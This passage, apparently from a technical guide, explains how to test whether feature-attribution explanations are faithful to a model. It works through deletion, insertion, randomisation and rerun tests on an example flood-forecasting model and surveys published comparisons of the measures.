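An insertion test runs the other way. The analyst starts from the quiet day, restores tonight's values in the explanation's order and measures how far the forecast still is from the original:

insertion score = (1/K) × Σ |f(x) − f(b with the top k inputs restored)|

Here b is the baseline and a low score is good. Restoring the upstream level leaves the forecast 1.15 metres short. Adding rain doesn't help, because the soil is still dry, but adding soil wetness brings the forecast within 0.05 metres. These three gaps average 0.78, the lowest score any order can achieve. Ordering by input size beat random order on deletion but has no advantage here, scoring 1.38 against 1.37 for random order.

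The best order for deletion scores only 1.08 on insertion, because restoring rain alone recovers none of the forecast. So different rankings of the same four inputs score best on the two tests. These results are consistent, since restoring the top inputs leaves the same record as deleting all the others. An insertion test with the same replacement values is therefore a deletion test that starts from the bottom of the list.

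A single ranking may be unable to give the best set of inputs at every length. If the duty officer could keep only one of tonight's readings, the upstream level would bring the forecast closest to 2.25 metres. With two, the best pair would be rain and soil wetness, which leaves out the upstream level. A single ranking works at every length only if the best set of n inputs is always contained in the best set of n + 1. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, call this property monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

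Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same two operations to a short list of fixed length. Sarpong and Commey define comprehensiveness as the drop in the prediction after deleting the top k inputs, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only those k. A good list has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For "upstream level and rain", comprehensiveness is 2.10 metres and sufficiency is 1.15 metres. Deleting the pair removes the whole predicted rise above a quiet day, but the pair alone reproduces less than half of it.

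Ozyegen and his co-authors also count how many inputs they must delete before the forecast moves by a set amount, 10% in their experiments. This count can favour a different method from the AOPC. They compared SHAP with simple omission, which scores each input by replacing it alone with its mean. On the electricity network, SHAP did better on the average over the first ten removals, but it needed slightly more deletions to pass the threshold, 14.1% of the inputs against 13.0%. For a flood centre, a threshold tied to a decision, such as the half metre in the example test plan, would be more useful than a percentage.

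### Using the sizes of the scores

All these tests use only the order of the inputs. Faithfulness correlation also uses the sizes of the scores. The analyst picks many sets of inputs, all with the same number of members, and for each set A compares the total of its scores with the drop in the forecast when the whole set is gone:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in A, f(x) − f(x with A replaced) )

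The four flood inputs form six pairs, and the correlation across those pairs is 0.82. Using the sizes of the inputs in place of the scores gives 0.12. However, the correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it would still be 0.82 if the software printed every score at double its true value.

A duty officer who reads "0.9 metres" needs a stricter check. Madsen and colleagues require the explanation's predicted change to be within a stated tolerance, ξ, of the actual change. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the upstream score passes because the predicted and actual changes are both 0.9 metres. The rain score fails because it predicts a change of 0.6 metres, but removing rain alone lowers the forecast by 1.2 metres.

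### Inputs that interact and inputs that substitute

Rain's 0.6 is only a share of its joint effect with wet soil. Deleting either input first removes the whole joint effect, so rain fails the deletion test without any mistake in the attribution.

The interaction also explains why the attribution order falls short of 1.80. Hama and colleagues show that when inputs interact, sorting them by Shapley value may not give the best order for the test. Sorting does give the best order when the model adds up separate effects, or applies an increasing function to their sum, as logistic regression does. Grouping rain with soil wetness turns the flood model into a simple sum. The groups score 1.2, 0.9 and −0.05 metres, the effect of removing each group matches its score exactly, and no other order of the groups does better over the first two removals.

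Interactions between inputs also affect the random control. Hama and his co-authors draw a straight line from the original forecast to the baseline forecast and measure the area between that line and the deletion curve. Without interactions, random orders average zero on this measure. For the flood forecast, the attribution order scores 2.03 and random orders average 1.00. An analyst who compared 2.03 with zero would greatly overstate the explanation's success, so it is safer to run the random orders than to assume they average zero.

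Inputs that can substitute for each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose the flood model used the higher of two upstream gauges, and both read 1 tonight. Deleting either gauge would leave the forecast unchanged, because the model would use the other, but deleting both would lower it by 0.9 metres. The Shapley value fairly assigns 0.45 metres to each gauge, but an analyst who deleted inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

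Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TempShap*, using forecasts of air temperature, electrical transformer oil temperature, and exchange rates. They treated each past value of each variable as a separate input, giving 336 inputs for the weather data. Removing one value at a time underrated values that could replace one another. Shapley scores ranked the inputs better in deletion tests that replaced values with the training mean, on data not used to make the rankings. These scores measure effects on forecast error, averaged over many forecasts, so the result supports the general approach but does not establish what a test of one night's explanation would show.

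As with the blocks of lags, an analyst working on a river should delete neighbouring readings together before deciding that any one of them was irrelevant.

### Effects that cancel

If one input adds a metre to the forecast and another subtracts a metre, deleting both leaves the forecast unchanged. An explanation that names both inputs can therefore get a low area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) score, even though both are influential.

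This would happen on the very cold night when T = −14 and the other readings are as they are tonight. The forecast is 1.6 metres, and temperature, at −0.7, ranks second by absolute size. Deleting the upstream level moves the forecast by 0.9 metres. Deleting temperature next brings it back to within 0.2 metres of the original, and then deleting rain leaves it 1.4 metres from the original. The AOPC is 0.83. A ranking that wrongly put temperature last would score 1.70.

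Jang and colleagues repair this by adding up the movements between one step and the next. They define their measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), for a classifier's list of probabilities. For a single numerical forecast it becomes

CPD = Σ |f(x₍ₖ₎) − f(x₍ₖ₊₁₎)|, for k from 0 to K − 1

On the cold night, the correct ranking now scores 0.9 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 2.8 over three removals, and the ranking with temperature last scores 2.1. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked inputs first and should stay small.

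The repair changed the standing of several methods on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death. Jang and his co-authors compared 14 explanation methods. Four of them show the pattern:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, 20% of inputs deleted at once | CPD, 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.001 | 0.342 |
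| TIMING | 0.004 | 0.366 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP learn which parts of a record to hide. They tend to give no importance to inputs that lower the predicted probability, so the inputs they select all raise it, and deleting them together has a large effect. ContraLSP had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the 14 methods but the lowest CPD. The researchers who designed CPD also developed TIMING, a variant of Integrated Gradients, so its narrow lead is less persuasive than the reversal among the older methods.

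CPD also has weaknesses. If the analyst deletes every input on the cold night, all 24 deletion orders score 2.8, so CPD can distinguish rankings only if the deletions stop early. It also counts every fluctuation in an erratic model's output as an effect. Jang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate the score by deliberately alternating inputs that raise and lower the prediction. For a probability forecast, this probably works by keeping the probability away from 0 and 1, where it would move less. The procedure prevents such alternation by requiring inputs to be ranked strictly by absolute score.

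### Replacement values unlike anything in the records

The analyst's choice of replacement values can decide the result, so the test plan fixes them in advance. The values may still be unrealistic in combination. If rain and soil wetness are set to their quiet-day values while the upstream level stays at 1, the model has to forecast for a high river with no rain on dry soil. If the training records contain no such day, the model is extrapolating, and the analyst may learn little about tonight's forecast.

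Sometimes the values that replace a deleted input are impossible, not just rare. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests a classifier that first describes each stretch of a signal as a mixture of patterns, with proportions that normally add up to 1. Replacing them all with zeros breaks that rule, so the paper also tries two valid mixtures: equal proportions and the average proportions in the training data.

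In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed an early remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The analyst removes the highest-ranked inputs from every training record, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new model has been trained on records with these gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but it is a different model from the one in use. Without rain in its records, a retrained flood model would rely more on the upstream level and soil wetness, and its forecast for tonight might hardly change. That would show that the records contain a substitute for rain, but it wouldn't tell the duty officer whether the model in use relied on rain. Hama and colleagues call the burden of retraining the method's obvious downside, though they also ran a version of it to compare Kernel SHAP with Integrated Gradients.

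ROAD, short for "remove and debias", followed in 2022 and avoids the retraining. It keeps the original model and fills each deleted pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus some noise. A flood analyst could fill a deleted hour from the hours on either side in the same way. But a more believable replacement restores more of the information that the deletion was supposed to remove.

Madsen and colleagues argue for dealing with the problem in advance by training the model on inputs with parts missing. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a special token hides some of the words, so hiding a word later produces a kind of input that was common in training. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used two to 16 times as much computation. A flood centre could train its model with gauges randomly missing, which would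 also prepare it for real gauge failures. But the model would learn to compensate for a missing gauge from the others, so small changes after a deletion would be harder to interpret.

For a model already in service, the analyst can do an easier check with past records. The analyst can look for a night when the upstream level was about the same as tonight's but little rain fell, and copy that night's rain and soil wetness into tonight's inputs. If no such night exists, the records cannot support the experiment, and the centre should treat the result of deleting those inputs as unreliable.

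### Results that depend on what the model predicted

Replacing inputs with their quiet-day values works well for explaining a high forecast but badly for a low one. On a night with U = 0.1, S = 0.2, no rain and normal temperature, the flood model forecasts 0.29 metres. No deletion can move that forecast by more than 0.09 metres, so every explanation, even a perfect one, would look nearly irrelevant.

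Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found a similar asymmetry in real classifiers. They trained two kinds of neural network on four public sets of time series and tested five attribution methods, with up to 300 cases per class. Their degradation score compares two deletion runs:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (probability after deleting the i lowest-ranked points − probability after deleting the i highest-ranked points)

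The sum runs over m steps. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means the highly ranked points mattered more. On one dataset, three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, scored well for one class but around zero for the other. The replacement strategies with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

The researchers suspect that a classifier can learn to associate a replacement value with a particular class. If it associates a flat line at zero with class 0, replacing points in a class 0 signal with zeros only reinforces the prediction. They suggest reporting each class's score separately or subtracting a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the gap between their average scores, so a method that scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other drops from an average of 0.5 to 0.

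A flood centre should report the test separately for high and low forecasts, because most nights are quiet and would dominate an average. To test the explanation of a low forecast, the analyst can take the baseline and the replacement values from a flood night. For example, if the forecast for the quiet night above is low because there is no rain, adding rain should raise it. Setting rain to 2 would raise that forecast from 0.29 to 0.53 metres.

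### Disagreement with a known answer

Researchers seldom know which inputs should matter in real records, so they also build artificial ones. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid a pattern at a random position in each of many noisy series. The pattern was stronger in class 1 than in class 0 in four of their eight datasets, and longer in the other four. They then scored three attribution methods by how well the top-ranked points matched the pattern's position and, separately, by deletion.

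The two scores often gave opposite results. The explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by position, but better for class 0 in six when judged by deletion. The rank correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

Deletion could still be giving correct answers despite the weak correlation, because Baer and colleagues knew where they had put the pattern but not which part of it the networks used. A network can recognise a sudden rise in level from its edge alone, and a faithful explanation would then mark the edge and miss most of the pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. For a claim about the model, deletion is the more relevant of the two tests, provided that the replacements are sound. But because the correlation is weak, a good deletion score is not evidence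 that an explanation has found the real signal in the data, so a high AOPC cannot show a flood centre that its model has picked out the right cause of a flood.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* adds artificial series to its deletion tests for the same reason, but notes that they may favour its own method, because the patterns hidden in them have the same block structure that the method is designed to find. The flood formula avoids both difficulties because it is simple enough for anyone to read off which inputs it uses, but this also means it doesn't need an explanation method.

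### A pass for the method and a pass for tonight

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran deletion and insertion tests on a model that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90, for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. On 30 of these series, drawn at random, he compared deleting and inserting inputs in attribution order with doing so in random order. The average gap in favour of the attributions was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant, and remained so when he repeated the test with five different random backgrounds for SHAP.

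The spread between series matters more to a duty officer than the average gap. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.24 for deletion, slightly more than the average, and 0.44 for insertion, well above the average. If the gaps followed a bell curve, random order would beat the explanation for nearly one series in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. Kechyn says that the result supports the method across the population of series, but that individual series can be far from the average.

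It is also unclear which explanation passed the test. The paper's main method reveals named groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and credits each group with the change it causes. The deletion test instead ranks individual input positions, apparently by their SHAP scores, so it may not have covered the grouped explanation that a shop manager reads. The grouped scores also depend on the order in which the method reveals the groups, as the credit for rain and soil wetness would in the flood model.

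Results on one kind of data also may not hold on another. *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the past values ranked most important with their average and reports the share of forecast steps that pass its test. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, passed 99.1% of the time on electrical transformer data but only 44.4% on influenza records. Integrated Gradients ranged from 48.5% to 83.8%. Random rankings passed between 7.4% and 17.3% of the time. On two of the four datasets, they passed more often than rankings based on the model's attention weights, which some developers present as explanations.

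A centre therefore needs to test the explanation method on past forecasts from its own river, to see whether it usually works there, and also on tonight's forecast, in case the explanation on the screen is one of the exceptions. With grouped inputs, testing tonight's forecast takes only a handful of model runs, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Explanations optimised for the test

Møller and colleagues reason that if a high score on the deletion test means a faithful explanation, an explanation method should be designed to maximize that score directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of a picture so that the classifier recovers its original answer as early as possible when the pixels are restored in that order.

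Ra-NEM does well by the test's own measure, which is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers, it averaged 0.494, compared with 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first for three of the classifiers and fifth for the other. On one classifier, changing 16.8% of the picture in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the answer, compared with 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM also passed a randomisation test and was the least sensitive to small changes in the picture.

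The deletion score stops being independent evidence once a method has trained on it. A method could then score well by finding pixels whose removal confuses the classifier for reasons unrelated to how it handles whole pictures. Møller and his co-authors reduce this risk by training with three replacements for deleted pixels: black, blur and random noise. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, and stayed ahead of the two other methods they compared. But Ra-NEM had trained on these same three replacements, so a fourth, held out of training, would have been a better check.

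Anyone can do the same with the flood model by trying all 24 orders and presenting the best one, which puts rain first. That order is a good guide to which single reading matters most if it is wrong, but it doesn't show how many metres each input contributed. Møller and colleagues make the same point about their own rankings. An analyst who receives an explanation optimised in this way should test it with replacement values that were not used to make it.

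### Finding the cause of a failure

When the named inputs go and the forecast hardly moves, or moves no further than it does for random orders, the explanation may have ranked the inputs wrongly. But the deletion may also have been invalid, or other inputs may have stood in for the ones that went. Each possibility calls for a different follow-up:

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that supports it |
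|---|---|---|
| Invalid deletion | Repeat with values copied from a real, similar night | The forecast now moves as the explanation predicts |
| Redundant inputs | Delete the named input together with those that rise and fall with it | The group moves the forecast although its members alone did not |
| Wrong ranking | Delete each low-ranked input or group alone | One of them moves the forecast more than the named input does |

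Checking the replacement first makes sense because an invalid deletion would spoil the other two follow-ups as well. The step-by-step record is also worth checking at this stage. If the forecast moved away and then came back, opposite effects have cancelled, and the CPD total will be large even though the AOPC was small.

Suppose that, according to a faulty explanation, temperature was the main driver of tonight's forecast. Setting temperature to normal changes the forecast by only 5 centimetres. Copying the temperature from a similar but milder night gives much the same result, so the replacement value is not the reason for the small change. No other input closely tracks temperature, so redundancy is unlikely to be the reason either. Deleting the upstream level alone lowers the forecast by 0.9 metres. The ranking is therefore wrong, and the centre should withdraw the explanation, though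 the forecast of 2.25 metres may still be right.

If the explanation had instead named one of the two interchangeable gauges, deleting that gauge would also have changed nothing, but deleting both would have lowered the forecast by 0.9 metres. The centre could then keep the explanation but reword it to attribute the forecast to the upstream level rather than to a particular gauge. If the forecast changes with one believable replacement but not with another, the claim holds only for the comparison with the first, and the wording has to include that comparison.

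## Reading the three results together

A useless explanation can pass any one of these tests. Five ways of ranking the inputs behind tonight's flood forecast show which faults get past which test:

- Input size ranks the inputs by how far each has moved from its quiet-day value, which puts rain first.
- Random order draws a new ranking on every run.
- Reversed attribution turns the Integrated Gradients ranking upside down, which puts temperature first.
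- Shuffled top three takes the Integrated Gradients ranking and puts its first three inputs in a new random order on every run.
- Integrated Gradients ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their scores.

The table gives each ranking's average rank correlation with the rankings for random models, its average rank correlation between two runs on the trained model, and its deletion score (AOPC) over three removals. Each random model has three input weights drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. A good explanation should score low on the first measure and high on the other two.

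| Ranking | Similarity to random models | Similarity between runs | Deletion score (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Random order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| Reversed attribution | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Shuffled top three | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

Input size gives the same ranking whatever the weights are, so it fails the randomisation test. An analyst who skipped that test would probably accept it, because it never changes between runs and scores higher on deletion than the random orders' average of 1.37 metres. The margin is small, since ten of the 24 possible orders score at least 1.48. On a colder night, with T = −6 and the other readings unchanged, input size puts temperature first and scores 0.85, below both the 1.28 for random orders and the 1.70 for Integrated Gradients.

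Random order passes the randomisation test if the analyst only checks that the trained and random models' rankings differ. The stricter pass mark suggested earlier would reject it, because those rankings must be much less alike than the rankings from two runs on the trained model, but that comparison already includes a rerun. The reruns and the deletion test each reject random order on their own.

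The reversed attribution depends on the weights and is the same on every run. Only the deletion test shows that it is wrong, by giving it the lowest score any order can get.

The shuffled ranking is the hardest to catch. It passes even the stricter randomisation mark, since 0.07 is far below 0.60. It also scores nearly as well as Integrated Gradients on deletion, because temperature always comes last and the order of the other three makes little difference to the score. Only reruns reveal that the first line on the duty officer's screen would name the upstream level on a third of runs, rain on another third and soil wetness on the rest.

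Dropping any one of the three tests would let through a ranking that only that test rejects. Integrated Gradients passes all three tests and fails only the refit check, where rain and soil wetness ranked above the upstream level in an equally accurate model.

### From results to a decision

In the table below, "hold" means the centre withholds the explanation until someone has done the next experiment. If more than one row applies, the centre should follow the strictest verdict.

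| Result | Likeliest reading | Rival reading | Next experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails randomisation, whatever the other results | The method follows the inputs and ignores what the model learned | The test dropped the signs, left learned weights in place or used storms that were too alike | Repeat with signs kept, every weight redrawn and more varied storms | Withdraw, unless the repeat passes |
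| Passes randomisation, fails reruns and deletion | The ranking is mostly noise | The software took too few samples | Recompute with many more samples and test the result as a new explanation | Withdraw |
| Passes randomisation and deletion, fails reruns | Sampling error, or inputs with nearly equal scores | The method is random by design | Take more samples, and group the inputs that swap places | Hold |
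| Passes randomisation and reruns, fails deletion | The ranking is wrong | The replacement is unrealistic, other inputs stood in, or effects cancelled | Copy values from a similar night; delete related inputs together; delete each group alone and keep the sign | Hold, then withdraw if it still fails |
| Passes deletion with one believable replacement, fails with another | The claim holds for one comparison only | The model is extrapolating under one of the replacements | Look for similar nights in the records | Narrower claim: name the comparison |
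| Steady on reruns, but changes when inputs move within gauge error | The model behaves differently on either side of tonight's readings | The explanation method is unstable | Repeat the deletions at the altered readings | Narrower claim: name the leading inputs together |
| Passes everything except refits | Equally good models rely on different inputs | The refits forecast less well, or correlated inputs traded places | Drop the weaker refits and group correlated inputs | Narrower claim: this model only |
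| Passes everything | The explanation is faithful for this comparison | The tests share a blind spot, such as one unrealistic replacement | Try a replacement that the plan did not use | Report as supported |

The sixth row is the hardest to settle. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that common measures confuse a wrong explanation with an accurate explanation of a poorly trained model, and proposes a measure to tell the two apart. An analyst with a small model can do this directly by deleting inputs from the original readings and then from the altered ones. If the effects of deletion change along with the scores, the explanation is following the model.

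A failed refit narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks explanations across a set of models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, the faithfulness of SHAP explanations, measured by rank correlation, ranged only from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models, while random attributions scored about 0. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical measurements are correlated, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. In both cases, the SHAP explanations were somewhat informative about every model in the set.

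### When two tests disagree

Some conflicts come from the claim being tested and others from how it is measured. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness measures in a common form and sorted them into three families. In the first, the scores should predict how much the output changes. In the second, altering the named inputs should change the output. In the third, keeping the named inputs should preserve the output, or altering the other inputs should not change it.

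Tonight's rain score fails a measure from the first family and does very well on one from the second, because deleting rain moves the forecast by more than rain's share. More runs would not reconcile the two results. The analyst has to decide whether the claim is about rain's share of the rise or about what would happen without the rain, and use the measure that fits that claim.

Two deletion tests can also disagree when they use different replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms this for rankings of attribution methods. Shanklin and his co-authors leave open whether the choice of reference is part of the claim or part of the measurement, saying it depends on the setting. For the flood centre, an explanation relative to a quiet day makes a different claim from one relative to an average autumn day. But two ways of estimating soil conditions on a quiet day measure the same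 thing, so if they lead to different verdicts, someone needs to find the better estimate.

Sarpong and Commey offer a short routine for disagreements between attribution methods, which also works for disagreements between tests. The analyst first confirms that both methods used the same output and the same grouping of inputs, then compares their baselines and how each one fills in missing inputs. Next, the analyst runs each method longer to measure the sampling error. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if all of that matches.

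The least acceptable conflict is when an explanation fails randomisation but passes deletion. Input size does this tonight, and Guided Backpropagation did it on photographs. In both cases the explanation picks out something conspicuous in the input that also happens to matter. On a night when the conspicuous input doesn't matter, the explanation will be wrong, and nobody in the warning room will have had reason to expect the error.

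### Past storms and tonight's storm

A method's record on past forecasts and the deletion test on tonight's forecast are separate pieces of evidence, and they can be combined. Suppose the method has ranked the drivers correctly on 90% of comparable past nights. Suppose also that a correct ranking fails tonight's deletion test 10% of the time, while a wrong one passes 25% of the time, which is about how often a random order matches the score of Integrated Gradients on the flood forecast. All three figures are invented. If tonight's explanation passes, the probability that it is correct is

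0.9 × 0.9/(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.97

and if it fails, the probability is

0.9 × 0.1/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.55

When the method has a good record, a pass adds little confidence, but a failure removes most of the confidence the record gave. If the method had no record and the analyst started from even odds, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.78. The centre should therefore build a record before the flood season and still run the test on the night.

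The 90% has to be measured on nights like tonight, and by counting explanations one by one, because an average score can hide extreme cases. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports results for feature ablation, which scores each input by replacing it alone. In one group of results, a small nudge to the inputs changed the explanation by only 0.27 on average, but the largest change was 72.6.

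A correct explanation can also fail tonight. On the very cold night, when opposite effects cancel, the correct ranking scores 0.83 on deletion, below the average of 1.15 for random orders. A centre that applied the usual pass mark would hold back a correct explanation until someone deleted each input alone.

### How many seeds and controls

If the same input ranks first in all of n reruns, the analyst can be 95% confident that it would lose first place in at most

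1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of all possible reruns. For 20 reruns, that limit is 14%. The example test plan accepts 19 out of 20, and with one disagreement the limit rises to 22%. So a top-ranked input that passes the plan might still change on one run in five. An analyst who wants to bring the limit down to 5% needs 59 reruns without a disagreement. For a model as small as the flood example this takes no time at all, and a method with no random step needs only one rerun, to confirm that it really has none.

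The same formula applies to refits, which take far more resources to run. Even if ten refits all agree, up to about a quarter of refits could still give a different driver. A centre that can run only ten should report that number and avoid words like "always".

The number of possible orders limits the deletion test. The flood model's best order scores 1.80, but two of the 24 orders reach that score, so a random order would match it 8% of the time. No ranking of these four inputs can pass at the usual 5% level on tonight's forecast alone. Grouping rain with soil wetness makes this worse, because three groups have only six orders. On a single night with grouped inputs, the analyst learns more by comparing each group's score with the effect of deleting that group. All three scores match tonight, whereas a random ranking would not predict the size of any effect.

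Testing on more nights also helps, because a method that drew a new random ranking each night would have a 1 in 64 chance of landing in the top quarter of orders three nights in a row. But a method that always put the upstream level first could do that on any three ordinary floods, so the nights need to have different drivers.

### Trying methods until one passes

If an analyst draws four random rankings and tests each on tonight's forecast, the chance that at least one scores as well as Integrated Gradients is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If one does, and the analyst reports only the best of the four, the reader sees a deletion score of 1.70 or more and cannot tell that the ranking was random.

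The same arithmetic applies to real explanation methods, although they aren't random draws and fewer bad ones pass a stricter test. If five useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest protection is to name the method in the test plan. If the centre wants to compare several methods, it can choose one using some past storms and test it on others.

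Another protection is to require smaller p-values as the number of methods grows. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, did this for comparisons between image explanation methods, using the Holm correction. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Some of their comparisons involved 96 tests. If no real differences existed, about five of those tests would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. With the correction, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0005.

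If a flood centre tries five methods, the best one would need a p-value below 0.01, which requires at least 100 random controls. The correction works only if the analyst counts every method tried, including those abandoned after a quick look.

Requiring one explanation to pass several tests makes a false pass less likely and a false failure more likely. If each of the three tests wrongly rejects a sound explanation 5% of the time, up to 15% of sound explanations will fail at least one. That is a reason to follow up a failure before withdrawing anything.

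### How far the measures agree

Published comparisons give no single answer, largely because they compare different measures on different kinds of method.

Kavak and Wachinger scored 15 attribution methods on nine measures, using three sets of photographs and two classifiers. Five measures concerned faithfulness, three checked whether the explanation fell on the object in the picture, and one checked whether the explanation changed when the researchers asked about a different class. On the classifier where they could run it, Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map whichever class they asked about, with a similarity of 0.98. Deconvolution, a related method, scored 0.9999. For both methods, the correlation between the scores they gave to pixels and the real effects of removing those pixels was about zero. Yet the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 84% of the time for Guided Backpropagation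 and 78% for Deconvolution, so someone who judged the methods only by whether they pointed at the object would have thought well of them.

A flood centre can apply the class check by comparing the explanations of its three-hour and twelve-hour forecasts. Identical lists of inputs would be a reason to investigate further, though they would not prove a fault, since the same inputs may drive both forecasts.

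Even closely related measures can rank methods differently. In the same study, the plain gradient did better on deletion with signed scores (0.25 against 0.28, lower is better) but better on insertion with unsigned scores (0.35 against 0.24, higher is better). The top rank was more consistent across measures. A version of Integrated Gradients that the researchers proposed, which averages over 16 random-noise baselines, came first on seven measures and second on the other two. The researchers replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training pictures, which is closer to the average of their noise than to a black baseline, so the deletion test may have favoured their method somewhat.

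For tables of data, the closest thing to a flood model's inputs, the 2026 benchmark of local explanation metrics covers 32 datasets. It compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on three kinds of model. These are the average results for the models with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, on cases that every model got right:

| Method | Faithfulness estimate (1 is best) | Selectivity (0 is best) | Average sensitivity (0 is best) |
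|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Feature ablation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

LIME is the steadiest method but the least faithful on the first measure. Feature ablation looks far more faithful than the other two on that measure, but the paper attributes this to the measure itself, which also replaces features and records how the output changes. The three methods are hard to tell apart on selectivity, which removes features one after another in ranked order. An analyst who used only the first measure would have favored feature ablation because it works in a similar way to the measure.

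The benchmark leaves out randomisation, on the grounds that it is more useful for deep learning. That seems a mistake, since the shuffled-target version would have worked for all three kinds of model.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* also shows that how reliable an explanation method looks depends on the test. On house prices, SHAP failed the basic faithfulness test 6% of the time and a test of whether attributions respond in proportion 51% of the time. On wine quality, the figures were 26% and 70%. A report that quoted only the first test would make SHAP look far more reliable on house prices than a report that quoted only the second.

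Møller and colleagues found much closer agreement on photographs. For the six methods they scored on all four classifiers, the ranking by deletion and insertion matches the ranking by robustness to noise, except that the last two methods swap places. The randomisation test barely separates the six. Each method's explanations of the trained and randomised models had an average rank correlation between −0.02 and 0.14, so all six would pass. The two methods with correlations closest to zero were among the three worst on deletion and insertion.

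Older work on time series suggests the opposite. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on six measures and found almost no correlation between the measures, and no method did well on all six. Two versions of the deletion test favoured different methods. Grad-CAM was among the best when the researchers replaced single time points, but scored comparatively low when they replaced a continuous stretch. Random maps did well on the randomisation test, as expected. But on one network and dataset they also scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which made the researchers doubt the other methods' scores there.

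The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that measures agree when the methods share a trait that affects all the measures. Several of the methods that did well in the photograph study produce smooth maps, and smoothness probably helps on both the noise and deletion tests. A centre's river model has no pixels to smooth, so this agreement doesn't justify skipping one of the two tests. Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and randomisation first, and then robustness, since a robust explanation is not useful if it doesn't reflect the model.

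### The argument over a minimum bar

Sarpong and Commey propose that every study using attributions report ten items, including the random seeds, the sample sizes, the result of at least one randomisation test, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want a checklist, with faithfulness tests that match the explanation's stated purpose and experiments that could prove the claim wrong. They accept that no single paper may meet every item, but point out that earlier work has met each one separately.

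The best argument for a fixed minimum set of tests is that some failures matter for every purpose. If an explanation doesn't depend on the model's weights, a flood forecaster, a doctor or a loan applicant can't use it to find out what the model learned. A fixed set also makes it harder to leave out a test that went badly.

But a checklist can produce numbers that nobody can interpret. One of Sarpong and Commey's two worked examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 for an image classifier, without a random ranking's score for comparison. The other, for a credit model, reports faithfulness but not stability, although the checklist asks for both. Since Sarpong and Commey missed an item on their own checklist, a busy warning centre is likely to miss some too.

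Opponents object mainly to universal thresholds. Nauta and colleagues treat explanation quality as 12 separate properties, each a matter of degree. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) rejects universal thresholds for language models' explanations of human decisions, because a measure that suits one kind of claim can be irrelevant to another. It would standardise what researchers must report and let them choose the measure: "metric selection, not metric universalization".

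Shanklin and his co-authors give an example from lending that shows why the choice can't be automatic. A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If one of the unlisted factors was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

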